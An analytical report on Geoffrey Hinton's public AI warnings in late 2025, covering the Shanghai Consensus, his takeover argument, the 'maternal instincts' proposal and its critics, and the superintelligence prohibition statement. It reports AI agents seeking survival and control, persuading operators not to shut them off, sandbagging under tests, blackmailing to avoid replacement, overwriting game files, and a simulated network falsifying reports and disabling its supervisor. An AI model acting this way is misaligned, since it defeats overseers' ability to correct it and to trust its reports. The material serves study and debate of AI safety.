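# Geoffrey Hinton's public warnings about AI, July to December 2025

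## Hinton's views by mid-2025 and his visit to Shanghai in July

Geoffrey Hinton is an English-born computer scientist and professor emeritus at the University of Toronto. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between simulated brain cells. In 2012 he and two graduate students built a network that could identify basic objects in pictures. Fortune (2024) counted this work among the foundations of today's AI.

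Hinton spent about a decade at Google and left in 2023. The usual explanation is that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, a July 2025 podcast interview, gives that as part of the reason. But according to Red Hot Cyber, he said over lunch in London that he left mainly because of his age, and took the opportunity to talk about the risks.

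Hinton worries most about superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Journalists covering his talks often write "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which strictly means AI that matches humans across most of those tasks. He expects the danger to come from AI agents, systems that take a series of actions on their own to pursue a goal. An agent may acquire subgoals, such as staying switched on or gaining control, because they help it achieve its main goal. The result could be loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct, restrain or switch off the system.

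In December 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within three decades at 10 to 20%. He didn't use a model to calculate the figure, so it is best read as a measure of how worried he is. In October 2025 he told the comedian Jon Stewart, "People use their gut feelings to make predictions like I do" (transcribed in The Singju Post's *AI*, 2025).

### The Shanghai Consensus

Hinton took these views to Shanghai in July 2025, apparently on his first visit to China, according to *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI. He first attended the fourth meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that began in 2023 and brings together senior Chinese and Western scientists. The meeting ran from 22 to 25 July and focused on AI systems that deceive the people who build and test them.

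The participants signed a statement, the Shanghai Consensus, which IDAIS summarises on its website. They called for developers to be required to provide safety assurance through rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and monitoring before and after release. They also called for the international community to set red lines, meaning AI behaviours or uses that must never be allowed, and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Finally, they called for researchers to develop systems that are safe by design, so that safety does not have to be added later.

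The official list of signatories has 32 names. Hinton's comes first, followed by Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only Turing Award winner, and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal. Stuart Russell of Berkeley signed, as did the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying and two officials of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank. The few signatories from industry included Sam Bowman of Anthropic, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up StepFun, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's xAI. No one from Zhipu AI or ByteDance is on the Shanghai list, although Zhipu's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research had both signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing in March 2024.

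The Shanghai statement repeats much of the content of earlier IDAIS statements, but it describes some of the danger as present rather than future. At Oxford in 2023, the scientists wrote that "future AI systems may escape human control altogether", as quoted in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. In Beijing, where Hinton first signed, they proposed a ban on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves, seek power or deceive their creators. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued at Venice in September 2024, still described loss of control as a risk for the coming decades. The Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems today already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". This implies that developers had reached, or come close to, at least one of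 the red lines proposed in Beijing within sixteen months.

On 24 July, during the dialogue, Hinton met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, the party's 24-man leadership body. Yao, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie also attended. Hinton later treated this conversation as important.

### The keynote

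Hinton gave a keynote on 26 July, the opening day of the World AI Conference (WAIC), which is held every year in Shanghai with the Chinese government's backing. He presented a single chain of argument under the title "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?" *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) notes that he has used this title for nearly all his talks since leaving Google.

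The lecture begins with Hinton's view that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, understand words in much the same way as people do. As he explained at more length to Stewart, a concept in the brain is a group of neurons that fire together, and these groups overlap, so "cat" and "dog" share the neurons for being animate or hairy. In a language model, the preceding words activate simulated neurons that represent features of meaning. These neurons interact, and the model picks a next word that fits the result. Many people dispute that this amounts to understanding. Hinton went further in Shanghai, remarking that chatbots are already conscious. The rest of the lecture depends only on the weaker claim that brains and neural networks do comparable work, and so can be compared as two kinds of hardware for the same job.

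Hinton argues that digital intelligence wins this comparison because of how it shares what it learns. People have to pass on knowledge in sentences, which carry about 100 bits each. They can't copy connection strengths from one brain to another, because no two brains have the same wiring. Identical copies of a digital network can share changes to their connection strengths directly. Suppose a thousand copies each read a different part of the internet. Each works out how its own reading should change every connection, and all of them then apply the average change, so each copy gains something from what the others read.

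The gap in bandwidth is enormous. In a network with a trillion connections and 16 bits for each, for example, one exchange moves 16 trillion bits, as much as 160 billion sentences at 100 bits each. This overstates the machine's advantage somewhat, because 100 bits is an estimate of the information in a sentence while 16 trillion is a quantity of storage, and much of what the copies exchange is redundant. But the copies would still be far ahead if the figure were a million times smaller. The point also mattered to Hinton personally. He told Stewart that early in 2023, while working on analog versions of neural networks, he came to see digital ones as "just a better form of computation than us". Until then he had assumed there would be plenty of time to worry about a takeover.

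*'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) reports that Hinton told the audience AI agents "will want to do two things": survive, and achieve the goals people give them. More control helps with almost any goal, so they will seek that as well. An agent cannot finish its task if its operators have switched it off, and a competent planner will take this into account without any malice or fear of death. How strongly real systems show such subgoals is an empirical question, so the Shanghai Consensus, which makes claims about existing systems, supports the lecture better than any analogy in it.

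Hinton argues that people could not rely on switching off a superintelligent system, because it would talk the operator out of it, as an adult can talk round a three-year-old. He told Stewart that someone who wants to invade the US capital does not need to go there, only to be good at persuasion. This is perhaps the weakest step in his argument, because he pictures one person with one switch, in conversation with the machine. An automatic cut-off would be harder to defeat by persuasion, as would a rule that the system can run only while several people who never deal with it agree. These precautions make his argument less certain but do not refute it, because people would have to design and maintain them, and the system could try to persuade those people over months.

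Hinton therefore compared humanity to someone with a very cute tiger cub, an image that newspapers picked up. The owner can either train the cub so that it never attacks or get rid of it. Hinton said that getting rid of AI is not an option, apparently for economic and political reasons more than technical ones, since he told Stewart that its possible benefits are too great for anyone to stop its development. That leaves training, but the comparison is gloomier than his own position because a tiger is born with its instincts, whereas developers have some say in what an AI system is disposed to do. A few weeks later, in Las Vegas, he proposed building maternal instincts into AI.

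### Sharing benevolence but not cleverness

Hinton ended by proposing that countries set up national AI safety institutes and link them in a network. Each institute would research how to make AI benevolent, using its own most capable systems if necessary, and share the resulting methods with the others. No country would have to share methods for making AI clever.

The plan assumes that rival states have a common interest in preventing a takeover. "People cooperate when interests are aligned," Hinton told the Chinese business outlet Yicai during the conference, and he does not think these states' interests are aligned on much else. For example, he expects no joint work on protecting elections from AI, because governments interfere in one another's elections. But he thinks an AI that escaped in America would be as bad for Beijing as one that escaped in Shanghai. He told Stewart that if China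 found out how to make a very intelligent AI that did not want to take over, it would gladly tell everyone.

This argument is convincing for sharing a finished method, because the side that shares it loses little and becomes safer. But applying most safety measures also takes money, causes delays or reduces performance, so each side would prefer that the other do it, even if both want the same outcome. Their shared interest also doesn't settle whom to believe. Stewart asked how anyone could know that a seemingly benign model really was benign, and Hinton conceded that models already pretend to be dumber than they are when people test them.

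Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University, has gone furthest in examining whether states can believe each other's safety claims. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues that the problem is structural, because an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models looks inseparable from those companies' interests to Beijing, and a Chinese safety pledge that no outsider can check does little to reassure Washington. Dong concludes that states are wrong to try to build trust first and cooperate afterwards, and that verification has to come before either. Hinton's network, as he described it in Shanghai, includes no verification.

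There were also practical obstacles. China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that its members appeared genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks, but expected it to have difficulty working with the United States. The future of the American institute was uncertain, the administration preferred to talk about opportunity, and attitudes in both countries were hawkish.

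Hinton's proposal also depends on research on benevolence being separable from research on capability. The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback gives some reason to doubt this. The technique, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they like, grew largely out of safety research, and it also made chatbots good enough to sell. On the day of the keynote, Hinton held a public dialogue with Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose programme is hard to reconcile with the separation. Under Zhou's "45-degree law", safety and capability should advance in proportion. For systems that exceed 99% of human experts in many domains, he wants safety to come from the system's own capacity to reflect, which is itself a capability.

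A more modest separation looks workable, because laboratories can exchange test designs, warning signs and reports of failures without revealing how to train a stronger model. At the conference, Zhou's laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for this, with red lines and early warning indicators for risks including self-replication and strategic deception, and a companion report gives results for 18 models tested against them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise has sections on evaluating systems and on assessing the risk of loss of control. Evidence that a method works on the strongest systems would be hard to share, since a method that controls a small model may fail on a large one, and each country most wants to keep its large models to itself.

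### Reactions in China and abroad

Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking leader, had opened the conference that morning. He said that the balance between development and security urgently needed wider consensus and that humans should always control AI. He also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, which Geopolitechs (2025) called one of the day's two main announcements. Its three aims were cooperation on innovation, narrower gaps between rich and poor countries, and coordinated governance. It had little in common with Hinton's network, since none of these aims involved sharing methods for keeping AI benevolent. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) contrasted Li's position with the low-regulation strategy for American dominance in AI that Donald Trump had published days earlier. Li also complained of a shortage of chips, which are subject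 to US restrictions on exports to China.

During the conference Hinton met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. According to the official account, Long said that China attaches great importance to both the development and the safety of AI, and Hinton replied that AI carries multiple safety risks and must remain under human control.

Chinese scientists were more specific than the politicians. Yao said that AGI was arriving faster than expected and that AI safety lacked the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). He recommended Shanghai as a world centre for AI safety. Zheng Nanning, a former university president who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, warned that an AI in charge of its own training could move beyond human prediction and control. Concordia AI found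 this notable because Zheng had not spoken publicly on the matter before.

Chinese news outlets each emphasized the part of Hinton's message that suited them. Yicai led with the takeover warning, while Pandaily's *AI 'Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025) presented him as an advocate of cooperation whose calls matched the government's own initiatives. Companies did only a little more. Five of them, including ZTE and Vivo, joined 17 others in voluntary safety commitments that CnAISDA released in revised form. The new text mentions risks "in frontier fields" without defining them, and the drafters had removed an earlier reference to agents, the subject of Hinton's lecture. Dong recalled that the scientists and policymakers in the audience "nodded gravely," and saw a paradox in conference after conference identifying the same shared risks.

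Some Western observers doubted that Chinese officials meant the same thing by safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), published four days after the keynote, points out that every model legally launched in China must first meet the internet regulator's standards, which deal heavily with political content. The sample test questions class a request for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes as "undermining national unity". The criticism fairly describes the rules in force that July, but it does not show that officials were unconcerned about loss of control. Evidence of their concern emerged within two months. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control, and about abuse of open-source models, in a new standards roadmap.

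### The Politburo member who understood

Hinton came home encouraged. He told Stewart that he had talked to one of the 24 men who control China, an engineer who spoke good English and had done a postdoc at Imperial College London. Hinton said this man understood the danger of an AI takeover "very well", and that Chinese leaders in general understand it in a way American politicians do not because so many of them are engineers. He therefore predicted that China and Europe would lead international cooperation on preventing a takeover, and that the United States would not do so for another three and a half years, roughly the rest of Trump's term.

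The description fits Chen Jining, but the published record of their meeting does not confirm the story. In the Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), Chen calls AI a strategic priority for the city and hopes to steer it in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction", while Hinton and the other guests praise Shanghai's progress. Neither this account nor the one of the meeting with Long mentions takeover, deception or any other particular risk. Concordia AI thought it likely that Hinton had raised loss of control with both men, because his public speeches dwelt on it so heavily. That seems right, and official readouts leave out most of what people say. But Hinton's own word is the only evidence for what Chen understood, and the views of one well-informed engineer who ran a city are weak evidence for what a government will do.

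On 24 November 2026 the party's discipline commission and the state supervisory commission announced that they were investigating Chen for suspected severe violations of discipline and laws, according to Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026). The Straits Times' *China investigates Politburo member Chen Jining, state media reports* (2026) added that the phrase is a common euphemism for corruption and that he is the fourth Politburo member to face such an inquiry since 2025. Neither report connects the case with AI. The United States joined China in launching a dialogue on AI in May 2026, sooner than Hinton had expected. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* discussed what might follow in those talks after a summit between Xi Jinping and Trump.

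### Xi Jinping on loss of control

Better evidence of Chinese leaders' views came a year after Hinton's visit, at WAIC 2026, the first Xi attended. In his keynote on 17 July (Xi 2026, *Full text*), he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also announced that the cooperation organisation Li had proposed, which began with 29 member countries, had been set up.

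Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. In January he had used the term at a Politburo study session about future technologies in general. She was not sure that he meant what Hinton means, because "control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before had also treated human control broadly, as the preservation of human judgment and power. But she noted that Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" may refer to flaws in the models themselves. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a real shift, since leaders' speeches used to leave safety to the end. She linked the shift to the progress of Chinese models and left open whether it was strategic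 or opportunistic.

Interpretations differed more outside that forum. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from an American institute that has long warned of extinction, interprets Xi's remarks as a warning that AI could escape human control. Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, saw the event mainly as a pitch to the Global South and noted that Hinton, Schmidt and the other Western technologists of earlier years were absent. Arcesati proposed watching whether the speech led to more technical safety research or only to tighter control of the industry. By September China's AI regulator had also flagged loss of control as a risk, in the same month that a third version of the national AI safety framework appeared.

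## The August talk in Las Vegas and the "maternal instincts" proposal

On 12 August 2025, Hinton spoke at Ai4, an AI industry conference in Las Vegas, about what AI should be trained to be. He had left this open in Shanghai, where he compared AI to a tiger cub that people must train. He said technology companies want people to stay dominant and AI to stay submissive, and he expected this to fail because the systems will be much smarter than people and will find ways around it. *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, by CNN's Matt Egan, reported that Hinton instead wants developers to build "maternal instincts" into AI models, so that the models really care about people even when they become more powerful. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he said, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*.

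Hinton admitted that he did not know how anyone could do this technically, and urged researchers to work on it. He told Jany Hejuan Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he had held the idea for only a few months, that other people had thought about it before him, and that he had not read all of their work. For a while before that, he could not see a good outcome. It therefore seems fair to judge the proposal as a direction for research rather than a design.

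At the same talk he said it was a reasonable bet that AGI, here meaning superintelligence, would arrive in five to 20 years. He used to think it would take 30 to 50. He was unimpressed by GPT-5, which OpenAI had released days earlier, and thought it might have been a small step backwards. He later told Zhao that it had at first insisted he had never won a Nobel Prize. At Ai4 in August 2026 he gave a range of "the next few to 20 years" and added "probably less", according to The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology’s risk to jobs*.

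Hinton gives a reason not to rely on these numbers. He compares forecasting AI to driving in fog, where the next year or two is fairly clear but five years is already too far to see. He says that ten years ago he would have predicted that today's chatbots were 30 years away. His argument depends only on superintelligence arriving at some point, and it is urgent because that could happen before anyone knows how to live with it.

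### The argument in six steps

Put together from the talk and the interview with Zhao, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI will become much smarter than people.
2. AI agents will develop the subgoals of surviving and gaining control.
3. Keeping AI submissive will therefore fail.
4. Only one case is known of a much less intelligent being controlling a much more intelligent one, and that is a baby controlling its mother.
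5. Developers should therefore build into AI the kind of care that makes a mother respond to her baby.
6. A superintelligent AI could rewrite its own code and delete this care, but it would not want to, because it would care about the people who would suffer.

The first two steps are empirical. Hinton says that very few experts doubt the first. Tests provide some evidence for the second. Egan mentions a model that tried to blackmail an engineer over an affair to avoid being replaced, and Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, mentions a study in which models cheated at chess by overwriting the game's files. Such tests show that the behaviour occurs, but not how strong or common it would be in ordinary use. The claim that submission must fail is a prediction, and much of its appeal comes from Hinton's comparison of people with three-year-olds.

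The baby and its mother are also an analogy, and the word "control" makes it look stronger than it is. A baby can change what its mother does next by crying, but it cannot correct her plans, restrain her or replace her. Hinton knows this and even presents it as an advantage. The columnist Marie Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, quotes him as saying that you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". The maternal instincts proposal therefore accepts loss of control and tries to make it harmless.

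That makes the argument depend heavily on its last step, where the reasoning is sound but limited. Hinton imagines asking a mother whether she would turn off her maternal instincts so that crying no longer bothered her. He thinks most mothers would refuse because they realise it would be bad for the baby. More generally, an agent considering a change to its goals will judge it by the goals it has now.

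But a system would have reason to protect any goal from alteration, including a wrong one. If developers tried to make a system care about people but instead made one that cares about people's reports of being content, it would have just as much reason to protect that goal, and by then nobody could make it change. So this step in the argument assumes that developers instilled the care correctly before they had a superintelligence to test it on.

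Hinton allows for failures. He said at Ai4 that "most" caring AIs would want to keep their instincts, and he told Zhao that if one AI mother went rogue, the others might keep her under control. This would help if the AI mothers failed independently, but his Shanghai lecture gives a reason to doubt that they would. He argued there that copies of a digital network share whatever they learn. Systems that share their connection strengths will probably also share their defects.

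### Objections to giving up control

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who runs the start-up World Labs and is an old friend of Hinton's, responded to him at the same conference the next day. She said his framing was wrong and called for "human-centered AI that preserves human dignity and human agency". She said nobody should be asked to give up their dignity, or choose to, just because a tool is powerful.

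Li and Hinton seem to disagree less about dignity than about what AI is. Li calls it a tool. Hinton told the Las Vegas audience that developers are "making beings" and should think about more than their intelligence. AI doesn't need maternal instincts if it remains a tool, but if it doesn't remain one, Li has not explained how people could keep what she says they stand to lose. The two spoke together again in Toronto on 23 October 2025, an event listed in the University of Toronto's *2025-26 Neil Graham Lecture in Science* (2025). Hinton proposed there that maternal AI also protect people from AI that does not care about them. The University of Toronto's *How should we live with AI?* reports that Li preferred to ask what people can do with AI. In August 2026 she was still calling AI a tool and asking for "science, not science fiction".

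Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, agreed with more of the proposal, calling it on LinkedIn "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years". According to TechSpot (*Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are*), LeCun wants to hardwire AI systems so that they can act only to complete objectives that people give them, within guardrails. The two most important guardrails would be empathy and submission to humans. He would add many simpler ones, such as not running people over, and he compares them all to animal instincts.

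Hinton says submission will not work because a smarter system will get around it. This is convincing if the system has other goals that submission restrains, but much less so if submission is itself one of the things the system values. By the reasoning of Hinton's last step, a system that wanted above all to obey people would not want to delete its obedience. He therefore needs another reason to prefer care, which might be that an obedient superintelligence would also obey a dictator. LeCun could say that obedience leaves people able to repair other mistakes, whereas care without obedience does not.

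Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI and now runs the alignment start-up Softmax, is skeptical of trying to instill values in AI. At Ai4 he said that AI systems would keep trying to blackmail people and evade shutdown, and that a better approach was to form collaborative relationships between humans and AI. Hinton partly agrees. He told Zhao that asking AI to align with human values is like asking someone to draw a line parallel to two lines at right angles, because people's values conflict. A mother faces the same difficulty when her children fight, and Hinton does not say how an AI mother would resolve it. But collaboration normally lasts only while each side has something to offer, and Hinton fears an AI that no longer needs people.

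### Whether a machine can care

The philosopher Paul Thagard thinks the proposal fails at an earlier step. According to Boran's summary, he argues that computers lack the chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that human maternal instincts depend on. A machine could at best simulate caring, and Boran notes that this would not guarantee how it behaves when its incentives change. She wants governance and accountability instead.

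Hinton would probably reject the premise, because he believes that chatbots already have subjective experiences, though he concedes that most people think he is wrong. His proposal does not depend on that belief. A mother's hormones matter to her baby because of what they make her do, and an AI that dependably protected people would serve his purpose whether or not it felt anything.

The objection is stronger when it concerns motives. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* includes a reply to Thagard that accepts his conclusion but argues that biochemistry is not the whole issue, because simulated emotion is strategic. If a model acts kindly only because training rewarded kindness, its kindness is a subgoal. An agent has no reason to protect a subgoal that is no longer useful, so the last step of Hinton's argument would not apply. Strategic kindness is also hard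 to distinguish from real kindness by observing behavior, since models already behave differently when tested.

Human mothering is also a less dependable model than Hinton suggests. He says that evolution built a lot into mothers, including hormones and an inability to bear the sound of crying, and that they care for a child regardless of its abilities. In *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, Maggie Harrison Dupré replies that pregnancy and parenthood do alter the brain, but that women's experiences after birth vary drastically. Many feel no immediate connection with the baby, and the bond often forms over time. She quotes Chelsea Conaboy, a journalist who has written a book on the subject and argues that men largely constructed the idea of an automatic maternal instinct.

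This is partly good news for engineers, who might hope to train a bond that forms over time. But it is a weaker guarantee. A species survives if most mothers look after most babies, while one uncaring superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Instincts also respond to cues that can mislead. A reed warbler will go on feeding a cuckoo chick that has destroyed the warbler's own brood. Hinton mentioned at Ai4 that mothers face social pressure as well as instinct. People could hardly put that kind of pressure on a superintelligence, so it would have to come from the other AI mothers.

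Other critics objected to the maternal metaphor itself. Rogelberg wrote that Hinton wanted to give AI "the qualities of traditional femininity", and Boran called the metaphor sexist in effect if not in intent, because it treats care as women's work and self-sacrifice as natural to women. Hinton seems to think he is attacking a male fantasy. He told Zhao that technology executives picture themselves as the boss and AI as a brilliant assistant, "probably female", who does the work while they take the credit. Boran's complaint still applies, since a woman does the caring in his version too. Hinton could say "parental" without weakening his argument. Boran's more serious objection is about power: a few companies with their own incentives would build the AI mothers, and so would decide what counts as caring.

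### Children who never grow up

Even if the proposal worked, people could come to depend too heavily on AI. Stuart Russell, one of the signatories in Shanghai, has warned of "enfeeblement", in which machines take over more work and people forget how to run their own civilisation, becoming like passengers on a cruise ship. The philosopher B. Scot Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks people would lose something deeper than knowledge. He describes caring about things as a set of skills, which include noticing what matters, putting a vague concern into words, committing oneself without guarantees, and making and keeping promises. People keep these skills only by using them, and a system that drafts every message and picks the best option each time removes the occasions to use them.

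Rousse draws on Brian Christian (2025), who sees AI alignment moving towards a caregiving relationship and worries that powerful systems could spoil people. Christian thinks a good carer sometimes refuses what a person wants for their own good. The psychologist Alison Gopnik had earlier suggested that alignment researchers should learn from parents, babysitters and preschool teachers. As Rousse presents her work, good caregivers support the other person's growing independence without aiming at a fixed result.

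Hinton could adopt all of this. He told Zhao that mothers want their child to do the best it can, even if it will never be as clever as they are. But a human mother's authority ends when her child grows up, whereas in Hinton's picture the gap in intelligence never closes. An AI mother who overruled people for their own good would do so indefinitely, which is close to the loss of agency that Li objects to. One who never overruled them might spoil them.

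### Research on the proposal

Hinton kept repeating the idea, including on the American programme GZERO World, but researchers were slow to take it up. In November 2025 he took part in the second annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto, three evenings on how advanced AI can deceive and sabotage (Global Risk Institute, *The Hinton Lectures*, 2025). On the last evening, 12 November, someone asked him whether work on the proposal had begun, and he answered, "Not really" (Csaba Balogh, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, 2026). He added that it was the only way he could currently see for people to coexist with a superintelligence that has its own intentions.

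Almost a year later, on 23 October 2026, Hinton gave the Vienna Gödel Lecture. The lecture was to offer "a way of reframing the problem" of coexistence, according to the abstract in TU Wien Informatics' *Vienna Gödel Lecture 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton* (2026). Balogh reports that Hinton again proposed the relation of mother to child. The abstract includes no method for creating that relation.

Balogh, of Semmelweis University in Hungary, published his own attempt in November 2026. He argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. In his simulation, someone asks for a glass of water while a "child" network is busy with its own task, which he compares to a child playing a video game. The network has two steps in which to bring the water. It earns a token of thanks, R = 3, for bringing the water and a reward r for its own task.

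A penalty c for neglecting the request could make the network leave its game, but the network would still score higher by neglecting the request whenever r > R + c. A penalty of 100, for example, fails once the game is worth more than 103, so the penalty discourages neglect but doesn't rule it out.

Balogh therefore keeps care separate from reward. People supply a fixed list of harms, defined by what happens to the thirsty person. A missed request scores 0.2, poisoned water scores 0, and anything harmless scores 1. The network learns from this list to measure how acceptable each action is, and its own reward does not affect that measure. When the network acts, a veto removes every action that scores below 0.5. If that would remove them all, it keeps only the least harmful. The network then chooses among the remaining actions according to its own reward.

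The measure has to account for later steps. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. Continuing the game harms nobody yet, but it scores 0.2 because it leaves only one step, in which the network can either hand over poison or leave the request unmet. Replacing the water is the only action that passes the veto, and it scores 1 because the network can hand over a clean glass on the next step.

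What the measure learns from also matters a great deal. If a fraction f of its lessons comes from a source that approves of everything, the score for a missed request settles at 0.2(1 − f) + f, which reaches one half when f = 3/8. Another of Balogh's trials showed, on a small scale, what can happen when care is installed slightly wrong. He gave the network a way to falsify reports of what it had done. A network whose measure learned from those reports falsified them on almost every step, and the real harm was 22 times the unavoidable level while the reported harm was zero.

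Balogh tested whether care lasts by continuing to train three networks on a task that deliberately blurred the difference between harmful and harmless speech. He accepted a change only if the network could still make every required judgement with some margin. He then ran 486 short episodes, 216 about water and 270 in which the network had to answer someone without saying a harmful word. The networks said no harmful words in the 270 speech episodes and did no avoidable harm in any of the 486. In 54 of the water episodes, missing a request was already the least harmful outcome left. A network without the veto did avoidable harm in 144 of 162 starting situations.

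These worlds contain two to four people and a complete list of what can happen. When Balogh let two people ask for water at once, or limited the supply, the old scores allowed unsafe actions. He concludes that his work supports Hinton's claim that care and capability can be separated. He writes that he has no general result on Hinton's other claim, that a caring system would not want to switch off its care. His guarantees also assume that the veto and the rule for accepting changes stay protected. In a related trial, a network that could switch off its supervising "mother" did so when the reward for care fell below about 82% of the reward for its own task.

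It is also doubtful that Balogh's network is maternal in Hinton's sense. It would still earn more by playing on, but the veto stops it. The veto is therefore more like LeCun's guardrails than a mother's desire for her baby to thrive. Balogh also did not test Hinton's argument that a more intelligent system will get around restraints, because the experiment increased the network's incentive to misbehave but not its intelligence.

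Balogh also cites experiments on real language models, in which a model trained on another's outputs picked up the other's traits even when those outputs were only strings of numbers. The effect appeared when the models shared a base or behaved very similarly. A caring model might pass on its care this way, along with any unnoticed flaws.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) points to a problem that would remain even if the first AI mothers were perfect. Hinton's last step concerns what a single system would choose. When many systems copy themselves and compete, the kinds that spread fastest come to dominate, whatever any one of them would choose. The paper finds that selection can favour alignment if AI systems face serious failures from time to time and people restore the well-behaved ones first. But this gives people leverage only while AI depends on them. A sufficiently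 autonomous AI population could keep growing while the human population shrank.

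## Signing the October call to prohibit superintelligence

In Las Vegas, Hinton assumed that somebody would build superintelligence and asked what it should be like. Ten weeks later, on 22 October 2025, he was among the first to sign the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for prohibiting it. The institute (FLI), founded in 2014, is a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology.

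The one-sentence Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place at least until scientists broadly agree that the work can go ahead "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Scientific agreement alone would not be enough to lift the prohibition, and meeting both conditions would not oblige anyone to lift it.

### What the sentence leaves open

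A short introduction to the Statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". FLI's launch release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines it more loosely, as AI that outperforms everyone at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that beat all people at 60% of cognitive tasks would be superintelligent under the release but not under the Statement.

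Both definitions describe a finished system, but the prohibition is on development. A company training a large model can't be sure beforehand how capable it will be, so a regulator would have to set the threshold earlier, perhaps at a certain amount of computing power. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed, interpreted the prohibition in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* as covering anything that has a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence. This is sensible, but somebody would have to estimate that chance.

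The Statement names no body to judge whether scientists agree and sets no threshold for agreement. Hinton and LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio, disagree about whether a superintelligent system could be kept submissive, so a consensus that required both of them might never form. "Public buy-in" could mean the American public or the world's. The Statement also specifies no law, treaty, inspectorate or penalty to enforce the prohibition.

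### Who signed

The signatories at launch included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, as well as Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Bengio and Russell signed, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the businessman Richard Branson, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with the Duke of Sussex, who signed with his wife, Meghan. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

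These people signed for different reasons. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, wrote about machines escaping human control. Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelical leaders, called creating superintelligence dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary". Someone who thinks it immoral has no obvious reason to drop the objection when scientists declare it safe, so the coalition might well split if the first condition were close to being met.

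Signatures came in quickly. Hardin's release mentions "hundreds" besides the famous names, and BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reported more than 1,500. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported over 15,000 by that evening. By the end of the month there were almost 65,000, according to FLI's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and the number of Nobel laureates had risen from five to eight. The highest official count is 134,015, on FLI's list of its open letters. A lower and presumably earlier figure of 71,390 included 5,000 names from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. FLI verifies email addresses, removes duplicates and has a staff member review the names.

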